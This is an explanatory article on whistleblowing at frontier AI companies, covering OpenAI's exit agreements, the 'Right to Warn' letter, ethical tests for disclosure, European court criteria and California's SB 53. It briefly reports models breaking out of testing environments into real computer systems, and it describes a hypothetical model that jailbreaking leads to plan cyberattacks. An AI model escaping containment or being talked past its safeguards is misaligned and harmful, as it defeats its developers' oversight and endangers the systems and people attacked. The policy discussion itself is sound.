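# Whistleblowing and transparency at AI companies: legitimate disclosure, verifiable evidence and the cost of forged leaks

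## What whistleblowing means at an AI company

A whistleblower is a present or former insider who reports wrongdoing or serious danger to someone able to act on it, such as a board, a regulator or a legislator. At the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the insider is usually a researcher or an engineer, and the danger often has not hurt anyone yet. Much whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking, but a researcher who thinks a model is unsafe to release may have no lawbreaking to report.

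The public argument about whistleblowing at AI companies began in May 2024, when journalists revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to choose between their shares and their right to criticise the company. Since then, AI employees have complained to a regulator, signed open letters, passed documents to reporters and resigned on social media. Some of these people are not whistleblowers, and the difference affects who deserves legal protection and whose claims an outsider can check.

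### What insiders can see

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter from thirteen current and former AI employees, said that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely various harms are. It said the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

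Test results are the clearest example. Before a release, staff test whether a model will, for instance, plan a working cyberattack for someone who phrases the request cleverly. Outsiders see only the summary the company publishes, while the people who ran the tests know whether it is accurate. Staff may also know of security failures, such as a weakness that would let an intruder copy a model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief would need them to run the model.

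Incidents are harder to hide, though a company can still hide its part in one. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. The victim can see that somebody got in, but tracing the intrusion to a model under test may require records that only the developer holds. If the developer keeps quiet, its staff may be the only people who know that its model was responsible.

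Whistleblowers may also disclose that a company has departed from its published safety commitments. When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, it said it would commit 20% of its computing power to the effort over four years, according to a CNBC report published by NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI disbanded the team after one year, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company had failed to give it the promised computing power. Only people inside the company could see how much the team received.

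An insider's forecast should be treated differently from a fact the insider reports. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports this alongside a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. People could therefore learn that experts hold such views without a source inside Anthropic. An insider can add facts, such as a test result or missing computing power, that an outsider can at least try to verify.

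Governments have other ways to get information from AI companies. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) list pre-release safety evaluations, third-party audits, registration and reporting of harmful events, and note that the United States had made almost none of these mandatory. They also doubt that such tools would make whistleblowers unnecessary. Securities trading is thoroughly regulated, yet the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

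### Whistleblowing, leaks, dissent and resignation

In July 2024 OpenAI insiders filed a complaint with the SEC alleging that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower law by stopping employees from warning regulators about serious risks. This is whistleblowing in the strict sense, because people with inside knowledge reported alleged wrongdoing to a body with the power to investigate it. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by AIWI, which helps AI insiders find legal advice, five US senators wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly because of the complaint, but nobody has disclosed whether the SEC acted on it.

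A leak is any unauthorised release of internal information, whatever its motive or public value. The OpenAI papers that reached the news site Vox in May 2024 were a leak with obvious public value, since they bore on whether Altman had told the truth. An engineer who sends a training method to a competitor has also leaked. Calling an act a leak doesn't settle whether it was right, and the same act can also be whistleblowing, for instance when an employee sends a confidential test report to a regulator without permission.

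In public dissent, employees criticise their employer openly and stay in their jobs. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", several of his colleagues publicly agreed with him. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for solving alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. These statements are good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but they don't establish that those beliefs are right. Employees can also dissent collectively, as they did in July 2026, when staff across the leading companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow the pace of AI development. Nolan puts the number of signatories at more than 1,300, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break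 the internet*, puts it at more than 1,100.

Someone who resigns in protest makes a public point by leaving. Two AI researchers did this on 9 February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic, who posted a letter warning that the world was in peril from interconnected crises, including AI. Business Today (2026) quotes him as saying he had often seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation. That comes close to an accusation, but it doesn't identify a decision that an outsider could investigate. A commentator in South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) read the letter as more a moral resignation than a whistleblower document, which seems right.

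Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over the arrival of advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in a guest essay for *The New York Times*. She had spent two years there helping to shape how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she worried that building an advertising business on the medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs users had confided to ChatGPT creates a serious risk of manipulation. She did not object to advertising as such. The advertisements were already public, and her judgement about where they would lead did not rest on a secret.

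By early October David Robinson, the safety systems lead at OpenAI, had also stepped down over the risks of rapid acceleration, according to LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026). Paul's *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* reported that several people, some of them from DeepMind, left Google that autumn over its military contracts. These exits drew audiences of very different sizes. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while Sharma's had roughly one million in its first 48 hours. A similar post in May 2024 by Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg warns against reading anything into these differences. Repetition can spread both true and false warnings, so Coxon's larger audience does not make him more credible than Sharma.

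### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, even with true and public facts. The agreement also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, shares already earned as pay, which could be worth millions of dollars. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, those who signed became personally liable, without limit, for any financial or reputational harm they later caused the company.

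The arrangement lasted because the secrecy clause barred anyone who signed from mentioning it, and nearly everyone seems to have signed. AIWI traces the threat to equity back to 2017, and the arrangement became public only through someone who had refused to sign.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, after two years working on governance and forecasting, because he thought the company was neglecting safety in its hurry to build more capable systems. His first posts did not mention the exit contract, but on 11 May he confirmed in a LessWrong comment that he had declined to sign it and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Press estimates put the equity at between $1.7 million and $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI in future and was "not sure what I'd want to say yet". He was still bound by the confidentiality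 terms he had accepted on joining.

OpenAI retreated in less than a week. On 17 May Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation of the agreements that cited Kokotajlo's disclosure, and OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the clause should not have been in any document, and that he "did not know this was happening", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Four days later Vox published the leaked papers. Business Insider reported that one of them, a corporate document dated 10 April 2023, carried Altman's signature, and Vox reported that senior leaders including Altman had signed off on the provisions for taking equity back. The signature does not prove that Altman read every clause, but it makes his claim that he did not know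 harder to defend.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It said it would drop the non-disparagement language from its standard exit papers and release former staff from their existing promises, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Because of that exception, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) referred to a majority of past employees rather than all of them. If the memo is accurate, Kokotajlo never lost the shares he had been ready to give up. Outsiders can do little to check how many people OpenAI released. AIWI counts five who have publicly confirmed their release and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

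In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, wrote that his company had been removing terms similar to OpenAI's from its severance agreements since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. Two years later Andreas Kirsch, one of those who left in autumn 2026, wrote that Google staff were scared to speak about AI safety and warfare because their contracts barred public criticism of the company. In its statement to the press, Google mentioned internal channels for raising concerns and policies against retaliation, but did not address what the contracts contain.

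The "Right to Warn" letter appeared on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's memo. According to TIME, eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, which suggests that the memo had not reassured everybody. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

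It made four requests of AI companies. They should not write or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay. They should set up a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They should let staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as trade secrets are protected. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

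The last request is by far the boldest, because it would have a company tolerate some leaks. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily, and that concerns should go first to an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they argued, employees should stay free to go to the public. The request's weak point is that the letter doesn't say who decides whether a company's process is adequate. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and mentioned an anonymous hotline it had opened in April.

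Equity also gave OpenAI employees a reason to keep the company's secrets, whatever contracts they had signed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recalled that when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back. At the time, the company's commercial prospects promised to make their equity worth millions.

### Dangers that break no law

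The signatories also objected that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company that trains a model better than its competitors'. A routine internal evaluation shows that with some jailbreaking (wording requests to get around a model's safeguards), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could bypass, and it misdescribes the test results in public. It is highly uncertain whether this would be illegal before a disaster happened, though after one an inventive prosecutor might bring charges successfully, since some American criminal statutes are very broad. An employee who was fired for confidentially reporting the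 real results to a suitable government agency might well have had no remedy when Bullock and Arnold wrote, in mid-2025. The most important existing protection for staff at these companies was then California's general whistleblower statute, which covered only reports of legal violations. If the employee had known in advance that she might have no remedy, she might never have made the report.

The SEC complaint of July 2024 is another example of the same gap. The insiders were worried about dangerous AI, but the legal violation they could allege was in the contracts that stopped them from talking about it.

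Law tends to trail new technology. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had ruled on whether it was legal, successors with slightly different designs had appeared, and the Supreme Court did not rule on those until 2005. Some American workers already have protection for reporting dangers even if no law has been broken. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific" danger, and railroad workers may report hazardous conditions. California has passed a law on frontier AI with whistleblower provisions, and a federal bill introduced in May 2025 would cover dangers as well as violations.

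The narrower rule, which protects only reports of lawbreaking, still has some merit. Courts know how to decide whether a company broke a statute, but competent people disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A rule drawn too loosely could also let a disgruntled employee take trade secrets and present the disclosure as a warning. Bullock and Arnold take that risk seriously and favour protecting only reports of specific dangers made inside the company or to the proper officials. Even with those limits, a rule that covers danger will protect some people who turn out to be wrong, because they are reporting a judgement about what a system might do.

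When a report is false, it matters whether it was an honest error or a fabrication. An honest error is a false report by someone who reasonably believed it, meaning that a person with the same facts and training could have believed it too. For example, an engineer might misread a test log and report a danger that isn't there. A fabrication is evidence, or an insider identity, that someone invented or altered knowing it to be false, for example by editing the log to show a danger.

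## Deciding whether a disclosure is justified

An insider who reports a danger usually breaks a promise of confidentiality, and she may turn out to be wrong about the danger. Philosophers have asked when she may report it anyway, and when she must. Courts ask the narrower question of whether an employer or a state may punish her for it. The answers can differ, since the law might protect someone whose disclosure did more harm than good, or fail to protect someone who was right to speak.

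### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed a test for engineers who think their company's product is unsafe. As quoted in Lee's *DeGeorge's Conditions*, an engineer may go public if the product will do "serious and considerable" harm, she has told her superiors without getting a satisfactory response, and she has then exhausted the company's internal channels, up to the board of directors.

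De George set stricter conditions for a duty to go public. The engineer must also have "documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that she is right and the company is wrong, and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm. Whistleblowers often lose their careers, and it is hard to demand that sacrifice of someone who has only a suspicion or whose disclosure would achieve nothing.

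The demand for documents suits some AI cases well. Suppose an engineer holds a test log that contradicts her company's published summary. An impartial observer who reads both can see that they conflict. On De George's view, a colleague who has only heard about the log has no duty to go public, though she may have reason to ask more questions.

His first condition is more problematic because it requires that the product *will* do harm. An engineer who reasonably but wrongly believed it was dangerous was therefore not permitted to speak, even though she couldn't have known she was wrong. The condition also excludes harms that may never happen, which are the usual kind at an AI company. Requiring only a reasonable belief that there is a risk would solve both problems, but someone would then have to decide how large the risk must be.

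### Davis's complicity theory

The philosopher Michael Davis thought the harm-based view had deeper faults. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, he argued that it is inconsistent with what we know about actual whistleblowers, and not just in a few odd cases. His objections concern burden, missing harm and failure.

The burden objection is that we don't normally expect people to ruin themselves to help strangers. If whistleblowing is a duty to prevent harm to others, the duty should lapse when people would suffer as much for speaking as whistleblowers usually do, yet we think some of them had to speak. The missing-harm objection is that people can rightly expose a wrong when nobody is about to get hurt, or when the damage has already happened. For example, an employee who reveals that her company lied about last year's accident doesn't directly prevent any harm. Whistleblowers also often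 fail to stop the harm they report, so under De George's last condition nearly all of them would have no duty to speak.

Davis's alternative is based on complicity, and holds that a member of an organisation should disclose its serious wrongdoing when her own work would otherwise contribute to it. Taking part is itself wrong, whatever the consequences. This answers the burden objection, because we expect people to make large sacrifices to avoid doing wrong themselves.

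In the earlier hypothetical, a company publicly misdescribes an employee's test results so that it can release a model. Davis's theory gives her a strong reason to speak even if the release will go ahead anyway, because the company is using her work to mislead people. An employee on an unrelated team who comes across the same results has no such connection to the lie. De George's theory treats both employees alike if they hold the same documents.

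Resigning would not end the tester's complicity if the company went on citing her results. Defenders of De George reply that Davis misread both the theory and its standard examples, such as the Ford Pinto, a car with a dangerous fuel tank. Even if they are right, complicity explains why the duty falls more heavily on some insiders than on others, which a calculation of harms does not. Complicity is less helpful in deciding what to release, since an insider can end her complicity in a lie by publishing something far more dangerous than the lie.

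### The European Court's six criteria

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Its case law applies in the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but not in the United States. Its criteria for judging whether a disclosure is justified are still useful to an engineer in San Francisco, because the judges had to develop them in cases about real disclosures.

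In early 2003 Iacob Guja, head of the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office, sent a newspaper two letters that the office had received. In one, the deputy speaker of parliament asked the Prosecutor General to intervene personally in a case against four police officers accused of illegally detaining and ill-treating prisoners. The office dismissed Guja. The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that his dismissal violated his freedom of expression (*Reports of Judgments and Decisions 2008-II*, 2013). No law or internal rule set out how he could report such pressure, and the Prosecutor General had shown no sign of resisting it.

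The judgment, *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), gave courts six things to consider:

- whether the person had another effective way to raise the matter
- the public interest in the information
- whether the information was authentic
- the damage to the employer
- whether the person acted in good faith
- how severe the punishment was

The last of these is no use to an insider who has not yet decided, since nobody has punished her.

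The court revised the criteria fifteen years later, in a case about tax. Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist fourteen tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters. PwC dismissed him, and a criminal court fined him. The Luxembourg courts acquitted another man who had already given the same journalist about 45,000 pages. They convicted Halet because they found nothing "essential, new and previously unknown" in his documents, and so judged that the damage to PwC outweighed the public interest. A smaller panel of European judges accepted this reasoning, according to Media Defence's *European Court Luxleaks judgment*, but the Grand Chamber later in effect reversed its decision.

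In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that a disclosure can add to a public debate that has already started, because such debates are not "frozen in time". It also held that the public interest is strongest when the information concerns unlawful acts, weaker when it concerns lawful but reprehensible conduct, and weaker still when people disagree about whether the matter harms the public. An AI researcher whose company has broken no law can therefore still have a case, though she starts with a weaker one.

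Another change may count against the whistleblower. In *Guja*, the court weighed the public interest in a disclosure against the damage to the employer. Since *Halet*, it has also counted any other harm the disclosure is likely to do, including harm to third parties and to the public. If an employee published a model's weights, for example, the harm to her company might be smaller than the harm to others.

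The judges did not rank the criteria but weigh them all together, which lets them deal sensibly with unusual cases. It also makes their verdict hard to predict, a real disadvantage for a whistleblower who has to act years before any court reviews what she did.

### Authenticity, good faith and honest error

The European Court of Human Rights uses "authenticity" to cover both whether a document is genuine and whether the information is accurate. A whistleblower must check these as carefully as her circumstances allow, for instance by comparing a copy with the original, but she does not have to prove either when she reports. If she has checked carefully, she does not lose protection merely because the information later proves wrong.

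Sincere belief does not always justify a disclosure, as *Gawlik* shows. A hospital doctor in Liechtenstein suspected a colleague of killing patients and reported him to prosecutors. He had checked the electronic records but not the paper files, which would have shown him that the suspicion was unfounded. The judges did not doubt that he believed what he said, but they accepted his dismissal because he had not checked the paper files. Similarly, if an engineer misreads a test log, her mistake should not count against her if she asked the person who ran the test or had no safe way to ask, but it probably should if the explanation was in the next folder and she didn't open it.

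Good faith mostly concerns motive. The court gives less protection to someone who acted from a personal grievance or hoped for money, and it considers whether they sought maximum publicity from the start. It has also held that a person who relied on rumour did not act in good faith.

The emphasis on motive is hard to defend when the information is sound. A genuine log is evidence of the same danger whether the person who passes it on wants to protect the public or is angry about a missed promotion. The SEC pays whistleblowers because money encourages people to report true information, and the European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe their reports are true, whatever their motive. A grudge is a reason to check someone's evidence more carefully, but a poor reason to ignore it if it holds up.

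Someone who fabricates evidence fails the tests of authenticity and good faith, even if the danger is real. This includes an engineer who edits a genuine log to make a true warning look more alarming, because she is no longer reporting what she found.

### How probable must the harm be?

Neither De George nor the court gives a number, and neither do American laws that protect reports of danger. Bullock and Arnold's 2025 response to the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* cites several such laws, under which protection depends on how serious and how likely the risk is. One of them, the federal standard, lets government employees report a "substantial and specific" danger.

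On a harm-based view, seriousness and likelihood trade off against each other. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if the insider stays silent, *H* the size of the harm, and *r* the fraction of the risk that her disclosure would remove. On average, the disclosure prevents *p* × *r* × *H* of harm, and it is worth making if this exceeds *C*, the harm the disclosure itself is expected to do.

A disclosure can be justified even if the harm it might prevent is unlikely. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new model will help somebody carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. She expects that giving the test results to a regulator would halve that chance. Her report would save an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 5 lives, which is ample justification if the report only delays the release and embarrasses the company.

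However, the same formula can justify nearly any disclosure. A one in a billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive also comes to eight deaths on average, so an employee with a vague hunch about extinction would have as good a case as one with a worrying test result. Nobody can tell a one in a billion hunch from a one in a trillion hunch, yet that difference decides whether the disclosure is justified. A small probability should count only if it rests on something specific that another competent person could examine. The word "specific" in the federal standard partly imposes this requirement.

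It also helps to separate the probability that the reported fact is true from the probability of a catastrophe. A tester may be almost certain that her company left a failed test out of its published summary, but have very little idea whether the model will ever hurt anyone. She can report the omission with confidence and admit that she is unsure about the harm. De George's impartial observer could then agree that the company misled people, even if no document could convince him that disaster was coming.

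Some AI dangers also fit existing legal categories badly. Iskander Haykel, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that a public-health test might cover certain catastrophic risks but would less clearly cover dangers from AI persuasion. That is a reason to define the protected dangers more carefully. A danger the law doesn't clearly cover can still matter to an insider deciding whether to disclose it.

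### When time is short

De George's requirement to exhaust every internal channel makes sense for a car that a company will sell for years, but less sense for an AI model that is released on Friday when the board doesn't meet until next month. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a more flexible version of his conditions, in which the whistleblower must use as many internal procedures as is reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety.

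The European Court of Human Rights also expects employees to report internally first in normal circumstances. An employee may disclose externally without doing so if the internal channel is unreliable or ineffective, if she is likely to face retaliation, or if her information concerns the core of her employer's business. Halet had no reason to complain to his managers, because the tax practices he objected to were legal and were PwC's normal work.

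The same exception could cover a researcher who objects to something her AI company does lawfully and on purpose, since her managers already know about it. The exception shouldn't cover a skipped safety test, which a manager might correct the same day.

How much time an insider has depends partly on whether the company can reverse a release. A company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it later, although some harm may already have happened, but it cannot recall weights it has published. The insider should try the internal steps that could work before the damage becomes irreversible, and she can often alert a regulator in parallel. A short deadline is a better reason to skip a layer of management than to skip the regulator and go to the press, unless no regulator has the power to act in time.

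A flexible rule might encourage people to go outside too readily, but most insiders don't seem to need a strict rule to make them try official channels first. A strict rule mainly hurts the few who have no time to do so. In the Transformer article, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers reports that almost all of them had tried and failed to use an official channel before approaching the media or legislators, though this is one reporter's experience.

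### The case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret, and a few of those reasons concern safety. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the company's monitoring and can train away its refusals. Attackers can exploit an unfixed security flaw as soon as they hear of it. If a test shows that a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen, the transcript may guide its readers through the same step. A whistleblower who discloses this kind of information could cause the disaster she wants to prevent.

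Trade secrets are a harder case. One argument for protecting them is also about safety, since a leaked training method could help a less careful developer catch up. But the company also profits from keeping the method secret, so its claim that secrecy is safer deserves some suspicion. Colleagues have a claim to confidentiality as well. An internal chat log may contain the names, health problems or careless remarks of people who had no part in the disputed decision.

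The same conflict arises over state secrets. After Edward Snowden disclosed American surveillance programmes, James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee that the country's adversaries were learning from the leaks. He may have been right, but he was also defending the agencies that the leaks had embarrassed. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) calls such disclosures "political vigilantism" but thinks they may be justified if the leaker accepts suitable constraints and reveals something the public ought to know and deliberate about. An AI company has a weaker claim to deference than an elected government, though disclosing its secrets may be just as dangerous.

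Whether a disclosure is justified depends largely on whether it reveals *how* to do something dangerous or only *that* something dangerous exists. The safety argument for confidentiality is very strong in the first case and usually weak in the second. The public can learn that a model failed a biological safety test without learning any biology, so a dangerous test transcript is a good reason for a company to withhold the transcript, but not to hide the failure.

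An insider can often separate a disclosure's benefit from its harm by redaction. The engineer in the earlier example, whose report would save five lives on average, might post the complete test log online, including the wording that got round the safeguards. If there is a 1% chance that someone uses it to kill 1,000 people, the post would cause ten deaths on average, twice the number her report would prevent. If she removes the wording, or gives the log only to a regulator, she avoids most of that expected harm and the disclosure is justified again.

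Disclosing to a narrower audience also helps protect trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold recommend a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, partly because companies would then have less reason to fear that their secrets will reach competitors. But the recipient has to be able to act on the report, because a confidential report that is only filed away protects no one but the company.

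Redaction may remove the passages that would have convinced an impartial observer. To avoid this, a whistleblower can give the full document to a regulator or a trusted expert and publish only the finding. Readers must then trust whoever saw the original, but this is usually better than publishing details that would let anyone repeat the attack.

### Five kinds of information

The table applies these considerations to information that someone at an AI company might have. The judgements assume that the information is authentic and that the insider has done what she reasonably could inside the company.

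| Information | Public interest | Likely harm from disclosure | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concealed incident, such as a model breaking into an outside computer system | High, especially if the victim doesn't know who did it | Technical details could help others repeat the attack | Justified. Tell a regulator and the victim, and withhold the method from the public |
| A broken public commitment, such as computing power promised to a safety team and never delivered | Moderate to high, depending on how far safety relied on the promise | Mostly embarrassment, with some commercial cost | Usually justified. The size of the shortfall is enough, without details of the projects |
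| An undisclosed lobbying position, such as Anthropic's draft federal bill | Moderate. Lobbying is lawful, but the bill would affect who can stop a dangerous model | Low. Companies may share fewer early drafts | Justified here, though less clearly than the cases above |
| A model architecture | Usually low | Competitors gain, including careless ones | Not justified, unless the design itself is dangerous. Then describe the danger to a regulator |
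| Private gossip | None | Humiliation for colleagues | Not justified |

Insiders should be careful about treating a broken commitment as grounds for disclosure. In their comments on the California report, Bullock and Arnold warned against protecting reports of danger only where a company has violated its own policies, because companies would then have a reason to adopt weaker policies. Insiders could create the same incentive by treating every missed target as a scandal. They should consider what the commitment was meant to protect. If a safety team never got the computing power it was promised, important work may have been left undone, but a report published a week late probably doesn't matter.

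The lobbying case is the closest of the five. On 16 October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among American lawmakers, after Politico obtained the text. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported that the draft would let the federal government block a model if there was an imminent risk that it would kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or do over $1 billion worth of damage, but only with a judge's approval. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reported that the bill would also override state rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and incident reports. In June Anthropic had written that without a strong federal law, states should keep full authority to legislate.

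Whether the draft contradicted that statement depends on whether the draft counts as strong, and its readers disagreed about that. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects reactions ranging from Ketan Ramakrishnan's "astonishingly bad" to Charlie Bullock's "pretty reasonable", though Bullock thought the draft weaker in some key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. The draft therefore falls in the European court's lowest grade of public interest, which covers lawful matters whose harm is disputed.

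Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices that wanted to see its published ideas as a bill (quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Legislative drafters do need to try out wording in private, but this text contained nothing an attacker could use, and it dealt with who may stop a dangerous model. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, complained that the private approach had made it very hard for anyone inside or outside Anthropic to object. After the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the language on overriding state law, so publicity had some effect while there was still time to change the bill.

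Nobody has publicly identified the source, and how the criteria apply depends on who it was. A congressional aide who passed on the draft would not be an Anthropic whistleblower. The European Court of Human Rights asks about internal channels only where the person owed a duty of loyalty or discretion, and an aide owes no such duty to Anthropic, though perhaps one to the office that received the text. An Anthropic employee would have had to explain why objecting inside the company was not enough. She could have answered, as Halet could, that her employer was acting lawfully and deliberately.

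## Choosing whom to tell and what the law protects

A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. Whether a report qualifies depends on its subject, the job of the person making it, and who receives it. For example, California law may protect an engineer who emails the results of a failed safety test to the state's Attorney General, but not a colleague who sends the same results to a newspaper.

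### Reporting a violation in California

Many of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, so its law covers a large share of their staff. The state's general whistleblower statute, the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), applies to employees in every industry. An employee may report to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She may also give evidence to a public body holding an investigation or hearing. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of the law, so she can be honestly mistaken and still be protected. The company may not punish her because it suspects she is about to report, and it may not punish a relative of hers who also works there.

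The statute doesn't cover dangers that break no law, and it doesn't stop an employer from acting against someone who reveals trade secrets or confidential advice from the company's lawyers. A company might well argue that a detailed safety-test log is a trade secret.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has widened what staff may report since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. Each must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must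 also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

Because breaching these duties is now illegal, any employee may report a breach under Section 1102.5. A large developer that quietly abandons its published safety framework now risks a penalty of up to $1 million, whereas before it risked mainly embarrassment.

It isn't obvious which companies SB 53 covers. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was known to be a large one. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, so staff may know that the law applies to their employer before outsiders do.

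### Reporting a danger in California

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger without alleging a violation. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. She may report the danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

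"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
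- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. A cyberattack of any size also doesn't count if a human directs it. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, a company releases a model that will attack critical infrastructure for anyone who words the request cleverly. Since a person is directing the model, an employee might not be able to report that danger under SB 53. The company's misleading account of its test results might not count as a false statement about catastrophic risk either, because the same definition applies. The employee's best argument would rest on the company's own framework, because she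 can report a violation if a large developer promised safeguards against such attacks and then left them out.

Nobody knows exactly who counts as a covered employee under SB 53. The term could include everyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, or only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide. The law doesn't protect contractors, although one who works full-time for a single company might persuade a court that she is really an employee. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to the bill. AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, and these testers may have less protection than the employees who read their results.

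An employer that retaliates owes the employee a civil penalty of at most $10,000. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide by two advocates of stronger protection, cites self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year. The maximum penalty is therefore roughly a week's pay for one of these engineers. Around half of their pay is equity, which existing whistleblower statutes don't explicitly mention.

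A lawsuit is probably a greater threat to a company. Under SB 53, a court can issue a temporary order against the retaliation while the case continues, and can make the company pay the employee's legal fees if she wins. LawAI expects that she could also recover damages. Two whistleblower lawyers are less certain. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), they complain that SB 53 does not explicitly authorise compensation for economic harm or emotional distress.

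### Federal law on fraud and trade secrets

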